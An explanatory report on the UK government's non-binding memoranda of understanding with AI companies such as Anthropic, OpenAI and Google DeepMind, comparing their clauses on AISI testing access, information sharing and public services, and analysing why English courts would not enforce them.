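# UK government memoranda of understanding with frontier AI companies

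## What the memoranda are, who signed them and when

Since February 2025 the UK government has signed a series of memoranda of understanding with AI companies. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, which neither intends to be enforceable in court. Most are a page or two long. They cover research on the security risks of AI, the exchange of technical information, data centres, tools for scientists and the use of AI in public services, though the mix differs a good deal between companies. Each states near the end that the arrangement is voluntary, is not legally binding and does not determine what the government will later buy.

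The three most important memoranda are with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, makes Gemini. People in the field call them "frontier" companies because their general-purpose models are among the most capable. The British partner was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which existed from 2023 until a new prime minister broke it up in July 2026.

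### DSIT and the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak created DSIT while he was prime minister. The UK government's *Making government deliver for the British people* announced the change and gave the new department the job of making Britain the place where scientists make discoveries and entrepreneurs turn them into companies. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, thought it was a rare reorganisation with a clear logic. DSIT was responsible for AI policy and included the AI Security Institute (AISI), which does the technical work behind the security parts of the memoranda.

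The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models, often before their release, and researches risks and safeguards. Its stated mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It is not a regulator and depends on companies agreeing to give it access. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a DSIT progress report, says AISI has £240 million in funding from the 2025 Spending Review and over 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Cohere, so some testers used to work for companies whose models they now test. Ministers rely on AISI's results. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, by AISI's measurements, the length of cyber task that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the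 newest models were ahead of this trend.

AISI was working with developers before any of the memoranda were signed. The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The memoranda refer to this earlier work. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides say they will "continue their research collaboration", and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) refers to an "existing partnership" that may expand. At most, the memoranda deepened the testing of frontier models that British officials were already doing.

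The institute got its present name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at DSIT, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" would become "Security". Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee. The institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle had also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed.

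How much this changed in practice is arguable. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release that announced the institute's new security remit, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. But the institute also gained a criminal misuse team when it was renamed. The same press release announced the first memorandum, a growth deal with Anthropic, one of the companies the institute tests. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before.

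### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The growth half of that announcement came from the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025), published a month earlier, which made 50 recommendations to the government for building up the UK's AI sector and getting the rest of the economy to use AI. Matt Clifford is a technology entrepreneur who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*, lists three goals: invest in the foundations of AI, push adoption, and make the UK "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

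The most important foundation was computing power. One proposal was to create AI Growth Zones, where the government would help developers build AI data centres faster. UK ministers agreed in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response* that the country had to attract private investment and work closely with industry to build these foundations.

The memoranda trace back most directly to the fiftieth and last recommendation of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading* reproduces the recommendation, which is that the government should create a unit called UK Sovereign AI that could partner with the private sector, with a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". When ministers announced the Anthropic memorandum, they called it the work of this unit and said they would seek more agreements with leading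 AI companies.

The government's use of "sovereign" AI has varied. In July 2025, the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* described up to £500 million for sovereign AI as money for backing national champions and for partnering with companies like OpenAI. Kyle said in the same release that the partnership would give the country "agency" over how the technology develops. By January 2026, DSIT was describing the same sum as money to invest in and support UK AI companies. The government first pursued a British stake in frontier AI through American firms, and it seems to have become more careful about what it calls "sovereign".

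In that January report, the government's assessment of its own work, DSIT counted 38 of the 50 actions as met and said it had designated five AI Growth Zones. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, Onwurah wrote that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and meant to stay on as ARIA's chair, which she called a "clear conflict of interest".

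### Seven memoranda

DSIT published seven memoranda with AI and technology companies between February 2025 and June 2026.

| Company | Date | For the government | For the company | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 February 2025 (signature) | Peter Kyle, Secretary of State | Dario Amodei, chief executive | No end date |
| NVIDIA | 9 June 2025 (signature) | Chris Bryant, Minister of State | Ronnie Vasishta, senior vice-president for telecoms | No end date |
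| Cohere | 16 June 2025 (publication) | No name on the text | No name on the text | No end date |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 (signature) | Peter Kyle, Secretary of State | Sam Altman, chief executive | No end date |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 (publication) | Liz Kendall, Secretary of State | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | 36 months |
| ElevenLabs | 8 June 2026 (publication) | Kanishka Narayan, Parliamentary Under-Secretary | Mateusz Staniszewski, chief executive | No end date |
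| Cisco | 8 June 2026 (publication) | Kanishka Narayan, Parliamentary Under-Secretary | Sarah Walker, chief executive for the UK and Ireland | 48 months |

The signatories' names for the OpenAI memorandum come from the government's press release, because the published memorandum has no signature block. Any fixed term runs from the date of the last signature. If the parties signed close to publication, Google DeepMind's memorandum will expire around December 2028 and Cisco's around June 2030. The others have no fixed term, so they could continue indefinitely or fall out of use without anyone having to announce it.

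Counts of these documents vary. In March 2026 an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in the UK. Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*, listed the five memoranda that then existed and said that all the firms had a "significant office presence or headquarters" in the country, but did not say how many were headquartered there. Google DeepMind, the most British of the five, is based in London, but the party to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Three months after the MP's question, The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs* counted the ElevenLabs memorandum as the fifth of its kind, leaving out Cohere's. The two texts from June 2026 appear to be the latest as of early December.

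Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the core cases because they can offer a government early sight of the most capable general-purpose models and knowledge of what is coming next, which are the hardest things to get elsewhere. The rank of the signatories also supports treating these three as central. A secretary of state and the head of the company signed each of their memoranda, while junior ministers signed those with NVIDIA, ElevenLabs and Cisco.

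The other four are narrower or more tentative. NVIDIA designs the chips that most AI runs on, but DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) is about university research on telecoms networks, including 6G, and contains nothing on testing models. Cisco sells networking equipment, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026) covers digital skills and a scheme to make Barnsley, in South Yorkshire, the country's first "Tech Town". ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) is largely about making public services accessible to people who, for instance, cannot see well or read easily.

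Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, is the borderline case. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services, security research and defence, much the same ground as the core three. But its security part provides only that the two sides "may" explore research collaborations, and Cohere's models are not the ones whose release most worries governments, so the memorandum is useful mainly for comparison.

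### Agreements that look similar

The UK government did not call its partnership with Google Cloud, Google's rented computing business, a memorandum, and Narayan left it off the list in March 2026, but people could easily take it for an eighth. The government announced the partnership in *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* on 9 July 2025, five months before the Google DeepMind memorandum. Google Cloud agreed to help public bodies move off old computer systems and aimed to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030, and Google DeepMind was to provide technical advice. The announcement caused an outcry because so little of the agreement was public. When The Stack, a technology news site, asked for details, a government spokesperson said that the partnership contained no specific commercial agreement and sat outside the Procurement Act, the law on public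 purchasing, which makes it close to a memorandum in substance.

AISI also makes its own research agreements with companies, and the case of ElevenLabs shows most clearly how these differ from the memoranda. AISI and ElevenLabs announced a research partnership in February 2026, including controlled studies of whether people can detect AI-generated voices. DSIT's memorandum with the company came four months later and covered that research as well as public services and training. Anthropic and OpenAI also worked with AISI before they had memoranda with DSIT. Nothing in the text of either company's memorandum would require the testing to stop if the memorandum ended.

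The UK also signs memoranda with other governments, and these often concern AISI. Under a 2024 memorandum with the US, described in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries' safety institutes were to develop tests for advanced models together. In a wider 2025 technology memorandum, usually called the Tech Prosperity Deal and published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, the two governments undertook to advance the partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Australia signed a memorandum with the UK in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Canada and the UK renewed their 2024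 partnership in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

No AI company is a party to any of these, so they give AISI no claim on a company's models. The one link to the company memoranda is a commitment in Google DeepMind's to support the goals of the Tech Prosperity Deal between the UK and the US.

### Who holds the memoranda now

Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that Andy Burnham abolished DSIT within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. Both ministers who had signed the core memoranda left office at the same time. Kendall left the government, and Burnham sacked Kyle, who had by then moved to the business department.

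The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, sets out how DSIT's work was divided. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, was to lead overall strategy from the centre of government. Telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds government websites and online services, went to the culture department, and science joined business in a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

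The fact sheet does not mention the memoranda, so the department now responsible for them can only be inferred. The three core memoranda mostly cover subjects that moved to the Cabinet Office, so it is probably responsible for those. NVIDIA's includes telecoms research, which fits the culture department or the science ministry better. The wording of the memoranda helps only a little. In the Google DeepMind memorandum, the secretary of state acts "on behalf of the Crown", which continues whatever happens to a department. Cisco's names DSIT as the party, at an address in Whitehall. Because the memoranda are not binding, the practical issue is which official a company should contact.

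Narayan's office is now responsible for AI in general. Narayan signed the ElevenLabs and Cisco memoranda as a junior DSIT minister. He is now Minister of State for AI and attends cabinet (Penketh, *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS, the professional body for computing). Onwurah wrote to him in September 2026 at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee using only the Cabinet Office's address. He was still AI minister on 2 December, when the Cabinet Office published *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

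The change of department does not seem to have interrupted AISI's contact with the companies. On 3 December 2026, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the MP David Reed that the institute had strong relationships with frontier developers, "including Anthropic", and was still testing the most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). Elmore did not mention a memorandum.

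## What the memoranda say, clause by clause

Although the memoranda are not binding, their exact wording matters because both sides had to agree on it, and a company that writes "will provide" risks more embarrassment than one that writes "may explore". The wording is decent evidence of what the parties wanted and how much they were willing to say publicly. It is not evidence of what they did afterwards, since a company can quietly drop things it put in a memorandum or do things it left out.

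Four of the memoranda, those with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, deal with general-purpose models and have enough in common to compare.

### Firm, conditional and exploratory undertakings

Readers soon complained that the OpenAI memorandum contained little. Chi Onwurah called it "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. The Stack's *Much "may" and London summer hiring in OpenAI's deal with the UK* found no firm commitments by the company. OpenAI (2025) similarly described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". Judging whether OpenAI's text is unusual requires counting firm commitments by the same rule in all four memoranda.

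An undertaking is firm if a party "will" do or supply something definite, such as carrying on an existing research collaboration or giving a particular group of people a tool. It is conditional if it uses "may", "could" or "might". It is exploratory if the party undertakes only to explore, identify or seek something, even with "will", because "will explore" commits a company only to looking. Some sections open with a broad promise to collaborate and then list what this "may include". In those sections, the verb that introduces the list determines the category. An undertaking that combines "may" and "explore" is conditional, which is the weaker of the two categories.

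| | Anthropic (February 2025) | Cohere (June 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | Firm: continue existing research with AISI | Conditional: research with AISI, for instance on societal resilience | Conditional: safety research; safeguards to protect the public | Firm: joint research with AISI; priority technical access for AISI to frontier models. Exploratory: AI for national cyber resilience |
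| Information sharing | Exploratory: use of Anthropic's data on how people use AI | Conditional: deeper knowledge of model capabilities and risks | Conditional: a new technical information-sharing programme | Firm: enhanced technical exchange with AISI |
| Infrastructure | Exploratory: the AI supply chain and future infrastructure | Nothing | Exploratory: routes to the Action Plan's infrastructure goals. Conditional: a part in AI Growth Zones; research facilities | Firm: support for the launch of automated laboratories |
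| Public services and science | Exploratory: online government services; scientific progress; help for start-ups and universities | Firm: support for two fellowship schemes; models and expert help for the fellows. Exploratory: AI tools across government; defence. Conditional: pilots with government teams | Exploratory: uses of AI in government and business. Conditional: projects in justice, defence and education; skills workshops | Firm: priority access for scientists to AI tools; support for research on AI in education. Exploratory: Gemini for Government; a Gemini for England's curriculum; scientific datasets. Conditional: engineering help |

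Google DeepMind has six firm undertakings, Cohere two, Anthropic one and OpenAI none, so The Stack's count was right. Two of Google DeepMind's six are borderline. The promise to "support the launch" of automated laboratories has no number, place or date, and "joint research" could mean anything from a single paper to a large amount of work. Without those two, Google DeepMind still has four, more than the other three companies combined.

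Nearly all the promises come from the company or from both sides jointly. The clearest promise by the government alone is in DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic, where the government "will prioritize" public needs, privacy and trust when it designs AI services.

### Research with AISI

All three frontier companies were already working with AISI, so the useful question about each clause is what it adds.

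Anthropic and DSIT "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose, and will work together to reduce those risks. This commitment is firm, since Anthropic would have broken it by ending its work with AISI a month later, but it adds nothing new, since carrying on exactly as before would have fulfilled it. Anthropic's own announcement was slightly more specific, saying the company would keep working with AISI to "research and evaluate" capabilities and risks. Amodei used the same two verbs in the government's press release. The signed text does not use the word "evaluation", the usual term for AISI's testing of models.

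In DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI, the two sides "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks". This "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with AISI by developing "a new technical information sharing programme". The programme is the most novel idea in the document and could give officials a regular supply of technical knowledge from inside a leading developer, whereas Anthropic's memorandum provides only for continuing existing research. But OpenAI could choose never to set up the programme and still act consistently with the memorandum.

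This clause says that OpenAI "may" expand its work with AISI and supply information about model capabilities and risks, but both the government and a critic of the deal have described it as firmer than that. The government's press release announced that the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with AISI. The critic, Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, correctly reported that OpenAI "may" expand its work with AISI, but then wrote that the company "plans to" supply the information. Kirkwood's objection to the breadth of the public-services clause, which covers justice, defence and education, is stronger.

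Google DeepMind undertakes more in its memorandum with DSIT, under which it "will deepen its work" with AISI by exchanging technical information on frontier capabilities and their effects in the world. The topics include economic effects, emerging security risks and "indicators of accelerating AI progress". The British government wants to hear from inside a laboratory if progress is speeding up, and neither Anthropic's memorandum nor OpenAI's has anything as specific on this. The two sides also "will advance joint research", for which AISI and the company signed a separate research memorandum. Google DeepMind is to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models".

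If each company did the least its memorandum allows, Anthropic's researchers would carry on working with AISI as they had in early 2025. OpenAI would do something with the government that improved its understanding of the risks, but would not have to start a new programme. Google DeepMind would have to share information about the listed topics, do joint research with AISI and give AISI's staff access to its frontier models before at least one other party. Google DeepMind's memorandum therefore requires much more than the other two. The order could easily be different in practice, because Anthropic and OpenAI were free to do far more than they wrote down.

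### What "priority" leaves open

Priority technical access is the strongest promise about models in any of the four texts, but its scope is unclear. The memorandum does not say whether AISI would go ahead of paying customers, other governments or private testing firms. It sets no date, so access could begin months before a release or on the day itself. It also does not list the models covered or define "frontier". Testers can miss more when their access is limited, but the memorandum does not specify how deep the access goes. AISI's staff might get the interface that any customer uses, a version with the safety filters switched off, or a view of the model's internal workings.

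The missing date is the most serious of these gaps, because testers who get a model after the public does cannot warn anyone in time. A forum post, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, relays a TIME report that Google had already given AISI a model late, sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it on 25 March 2025. Such a delay would go against the ordinary meaning of "priority", but it would not clearly breach the clause, since AISI might still have received the model before other outside testers.

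In a January 2026 question, an MP assumed that AISI had received a later model, Gemini 3, before its release. If the MP was right, Google DeepMind had changed its practice before it signed the clause, because Gemini 3 came out before the memorandum. The MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their newest models. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The website Parallel Parliament republishes the exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). While the government withholds this information, outsiders will usually be unable to tell whether Google DeepMind has kept its promise.

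Ministers have not explained "priority technical access" either. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the company's collaboration with AISI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT on 2 February 2026, repeated the memorandum's security section almost word for word, including that phrase. Her answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), differed notably only in omitting "economic effects" from the list of topics. At the launch, the government's press release and Google DeepMind's main blog post both described research with AISI but did not mention the priority access.

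The word "priority" also appears in the science section, where British researchers "will receive priority access" to the company's latest AI tools for science. This promise is more specific because the memorandum names four of the tools: AI co-scientist (which proposes hypotheses), AlphaEvolve (which designs algorithms), AlphaGenome (which analyses DNA) and WeatherNext (which forecasts the weather). But the two sides had not settled what priority meant when they announced it. According to the UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the department and the company "will now work together to determine priority access". The press release also refers to Google DeepMind's "existing" models where the memorandum has "latest", a difference that would matter to scientists who want tools that are not yet available.

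None of the four texts promises testing before release, and neither "testing" nor "pre-deployment" appears in any of them. The closest language is in the infrastructure section of OpenAI's memorandum, under which the two sides may explore ways to strengthen the UK's capabilities in "training, evaluating, and deploying next-generation models". This provision concerns national capacity and gives AISI no right to see any particular model.

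Narayan told the Commons in October 2025 that AISI does evaluate models, both before and after deployment, "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Google DeepMind had no memorandum at that point, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had worked with AISI on testing since 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025).

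### Infrastructure, public services and science

Of the four memoranda, only OpenAI's refers to AI Growth Zones, and its language is weak. The company "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the Action Plan's infrastructure goals, which "may include exploring" its participation in the zones. The memorandum specifies no site, sum of money or amount of computing power. Anthropic's memorandum has a single line on infrastructure, and Cohere's has none.

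In the infrastructure clause of Google DeepMind's memorandum, the company and DSIT undertake to help get automated laboratories started in the UK and to deal with practical obstacles. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) announced in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* that the company would open its own automated laboratory for materials research in 2026, and the government put that near the top of its press release. But that laboratory is not in the memorandum. Baroness Lloyd later described it, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), as an independent project that Google DeepMind was paying for in full.

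The clauses on public services are nearly all exploratory or conditional. Anthropic and the government "are collaborating to explore" how AI could improve access to government information online. Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise", will "explore" a version of Gemini for government departments and "will seek to develop" one based on England's national curriculum. DSIT and Cohere "will partner to explore" AI tools for civil servants, and later work "may involve" the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds such tools.

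The companies make their firmest promises to researchers. Besides Google DeepMind's offer of science tools, Cohere undertakes to give its latest models and expert support to fellows on two DSIT schemes, one that trains specialists in other fields to use AI and one that brings AI researchers from overseas. Promises about government use are probably less firm because companies have to compete for government contracts, and a minister who signed a firm promise to use one company's product would seem to have picked the winner in advance. Giving scientists early use of a tool raises fewer such problems. It also costs the company little and may gain it some expert users.

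Ministers have sometimes made these clauses sound firmer too. In the same answer, Baroness Lloyd listed three "concrete initiatives" in the Google DeepMind memorandum: priority access for scientists, deeper work with AISI, and "support for the development of AI-ready datasets" in fields such as fusion energy. The first two are firm commitments in the text, but on datasets the company commits only to keep working with the government and scientists "to identify priorities".

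### How the drafting changed

Over 2025 the texts became longer and more specific, though not steadily firmer. Anthropic's, the earliest of the four, has one firm clause and a list of further opportunities to explore. OpenAI's covers more ground, with a section each on adoption, infrastructure and technical information, but it uses "may" throughout. Google DeepMind's, from December, is the first to name particular tools for scientists and to give AISI priority access to models. It is also the first to have a fixed term and a page of general terms, including longer clauses on procurement and data. The simplest explanation is that both sides had become more practised and more careful. Google DeepMind may also simply have been willing to promise more, and four texts are too few to tell.

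Much of the remaining wording is standard. OpenAI's memorandum opens its first section by calling AI potentially "the most transformative technology of our time", and DSIT used almost the same sentence 11 months later in its memorandum with ElevenLabs. Where a clause departs from the standard wording, somebody probably asked for the change. In the ElevenLabs memorandum, for instance, the company and AISI "will continue and deepen" their research. The clause follows the wording of Anthropic's memorandum but adds a description of the studies.

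Other texts from June 2026 used softer verbs again. On the same day as the ElevenLabs and Cisco memoranda, DSIT published one with Synthesia, a British company that makes AI-generated video, bringing the total to eight. (The signatures are dated 8 June 2025, a year before publication, which is presumably a mistake.) In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026), the company "intends to support" the government's AI training campaign, and the parties "intend to explore" a list of shared interests. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025) uses the same style and leaves "resource commitments and timelines" for later agreements.

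### What the texts leave out

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda have no budgets or milestones. Google DeepMind's expressly creates no financial commitments, and Narayan confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI's does not commit the government to any spending. Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd telling the Lords in February 2026 that work under the Google DeepMind memorandum was "still in its early phases for many commitments". Without milestones, nobody could check whether that work was on schedule.

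None of the three memoranda requires anyone to report on progress to Parliament or the public. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. In reply, Narayan referred the MP to the published memoranda and gave examples of work in progress (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The published memoranda contain no measurable deliverables, which suggests that there were none, though Narayan did not say so.

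A memorandum can be non-binding without having these gaps. DSIT's non-binding memorandum with Cisco provides for at least 60 work placements for students over four years, up to 8,000 hours of staff volunteering, quarterly reviews of the Barnsley scheme, joint progress reports and a liaison officer on each side. The wording is weak, since Cisco only "plans" or "aims" to do most of this, but in 2030 anyone with the figures will be able to count the placements. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is worded more strongly but is much harder to check.

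An earlier non-binding document, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), includes detailed administrative terms. The institute, an independent research body, agreed to review a piece of work for DSIT's AI regulation team without payment and to supply information about the project on request. Either side could leave with a month's notice or less, and the parties would settle disagreements by consultation. The memorandum also covered intellectual property and required each side to tell the other in writing within 24 hours if information was lost or disclosed without permission. The three frontier companies' memoranda have none of these provisions, although technical details of unreleased models are presumably more sensitive than comments on a policy project. The parties may have put such terms in separate confidential agreements.

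The memoranda don't cover what happens after AISI finds a problem. No company undertakes to fix a flaw that AISI reports, or to delay a release while fixing it. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have done more than the wording requires, since Narayan said in the same March answer that they had dealt with dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing their models.

The UK government also does not offer to help a company protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a hostile government would have good reason to try, and a developer might well want help from British intelligence and cyber-security agencies. The nearest line in Anthropic's memorandum is about "securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure", which more naturally means chips, power and data centres. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a clause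 on "national cyber resilience", but it is about the company helping the country. Hassabis and colleagues explained that the company would explore using Big Sleep and CodeMender, its tools for finding and repairing software flaws, to strengthen the country's defences.

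## How binding they are, compared with contracts, laws and other countries' agreements

Each memorandum ends with a clause like the one in DSIT's agreement with Anthropic, which describes the document as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Because of this clause, neither side could get an English court to enforce a memorandum. But several laws govern what the parties do together whether or not they signed anything, and a company that broke its commitments could still face consequences outside court.

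### Why a court would not enforce a memorandum

Under English law an agreement is a contract only if the parties intended it to be legally binding, its terms are definite enough for a court to apply, and each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. Judges presume that businesses dealing with each other intend their agreements to be legally binding. Two companies that sign a page of promises without saying whether it is binding may therefore have made a contract, which is why lawyers add a clause like the one above.

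The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed in *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1924) that such clauses are effective. Rose and Frank, a New York firm, sold tissue paper for two English manufacturers under a 1913 arrangement. The three firms wrote into it that it was not a legal agreement and that they pledged themselves to it only in honour. When the manufacturers ended the arrangement, Rose and Frank sued and lost its claim over the arrangement itself. It won its claim over particular orders that the manufacturers had accepted but then refused to deliver, because the Lords held that each accepted order was an ordinary contract of sale.

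Both parts of that decision apply to the memoranda. A memorandum itself creates no duty, but a software purchase, a data-processing agreement or a promise of confidentiality made under it can be a contract. The words "without prejudice to any binding agreements" leave room for such contracts. The published text may therefore not be the whole legal relationship, since AISI and a developer could have signed enforceable terms that outsiders have not seen.

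Most of the undertakings would be unenforceable even without the non-binding clause. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business agreed in principle to sell it to the Walfords and promised to stop negotiating with other buyers, then sold it to someone else. The Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate is too uncertain to enforce, because either side may withdraw for its own reasons and a judge cannot decide whether those reasons were good enough. The promise to exclude other buyers was also unenforceable, because it had no time limit. A company that undertakes to "explore" a product for civil servants or "identify" routes to building data centres promises no more than the sellers in *Walford* did. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access for AISI is more definite, but a judge would still have to decide what "priority" meant and what the government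 had given in return.

Courts can sometimes hold public bodies to promises that are not contracts, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. The best-known example is the *Coughlan* case of 1999, in which a health authority had promised a group of severely disabled patients a home for life and then decided to close the building. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise. The doctrine applies only to bodies with public functions, so a company might use it against the government but not the other way round.

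A company would probably fail as well. The promise must be, in the courts' usual words, "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and a statement that the whole document is voluntary is plainly a relevant qualification. Courts also avoid enforcing political promises. In 2008 they refused to hold the government to a manifesto promise of a referendum on a European treaty.

A company might more plausibly argue that years of regular meetings entitled it to be heard before ministers ended the collaboration. In the GCHQ case of 1984, the House of Lords accepted a similar argument from civil service unions but held that national security overrode it. Ministers would very likely also invoke national security in a dispute over AISI's work.

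### Google DeepMind's general terms

DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind replaces the usual closing sentences with a page of general terms. These terms read more like a contract, but they create no more legal duty than the usual sentences do.

The party on the company's side is Google LLC, its main American operating company. Google LLC's commitments can therefore cover Google Cloud as well as the London laboratory, and it answers to the US government, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

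The 36-month term comes with no clause on leaving early, renewal, or what happens afterwards to information the parties have shared. These would be serious omissions in a contract. Here, either side can leave at any time, and the term mainly sets a date by which somebody has to decide whether to continue.

The procurement terms are the most carefully drafted part. DSIT "intends" to follow procurement law. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in any competition, and neither side has to pursue a commercial deal. The earlier memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have one clumsy sentence instead, to the effect that the document "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". A reader could take that to protect the company from being marked down, the government from having to buy, or both, an ambiguity the later wording removes.

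The parties also state that they do not intend to do anything that could create an "organisational conflict of interest" in a later purchase. Typically, such a conflict arises when a supplier helps officials work out what they need and then bids to provide it, knowing more than its rivals and perhaps having steered the specification towards its own product. The risk is real here because the departments that Google DeepMind may help with engineering are also possible customers for Gemini. The memorandum does not provide for anyone to check for such conflicts, and it does not bar Google from bidding for work that its engineers helped to define.

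The parties undertake to comply with privacy law and to process no personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. This mostly restates the law, but officials can cite it if someone proposes an informal pilot with real people's records.

### The laws that apply anyway

The Procurement Act 2023 came into force on 24 February 2025, 11 days after Kyle and Amodei signed the first memorandum. It covers contracts under which a public body pays for goods, services or works, above a threshold of about £135,000 for central government. It does not cover a memorandum under which nobody pays anything. When a department wants to buy, it has to treat suppliers equally unless a real difference between them justifies otherwise. It can skip competition only on grounds listed in the Act, such as extreme urgency, developing a prototype or there being only one possible supplier, and having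 signed a memorandum is not one of them.

The Act encourages talks before a purchase, but officials must make sure that a supplier does not gain an unfair advantage from them, and must exclude the supplier if they cannot remove the advantage. Less tangible advantages are harder to police. Anthropic said its selection to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website built on its memorandum, under which it and the government had been working together on how to bring AI into public services. This is not improper on its face, but it suggests that a neutral clause cannot remove the familiarity a company gains from months of work with the officials concerned.

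Data protection law applies whether or not a memorandum mentions it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's memoranda contain no data clause, but if either company processes personal data for a department, the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires a binding contract with specified terms. The Information Commissioner can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The technical secrets that frontier companies worry about most are not usually personal data, so this law does not usually cover them. To protect those secrets, a company would rely on a confidentiality agreement or on the judge-made rule that a person who receives information in confidence may not misuse it, which applies even without a contract.

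Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds, and the authority normally has 20 working days to reply. The Act covers AISI, which is part of a government department, but gives no rights against the companies. Ministers cannot promise a company secrecy that overrides the Act, though its exemptions for commercial harm, national security and information received in confidence would cover much of what AISI learns about an unreleased model. Officials who want to withhold something as commercially damaging must first weigh the public interest in releasing it, and the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner.

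### If a company stops sharing information

If Google DeepMind stopped sending AISI technical information about its models, it would be breaking one of the firmest promises in any of the memoranda. A contract claim would fail at once because of the clause on legal status. Even if a judge allowed the claim despite that clause, the government would have to show how much information "enhanced" exchange required and what it had lost by not getting it. Judicial review, the procedure for challenging public bodies, would not help against a private company.

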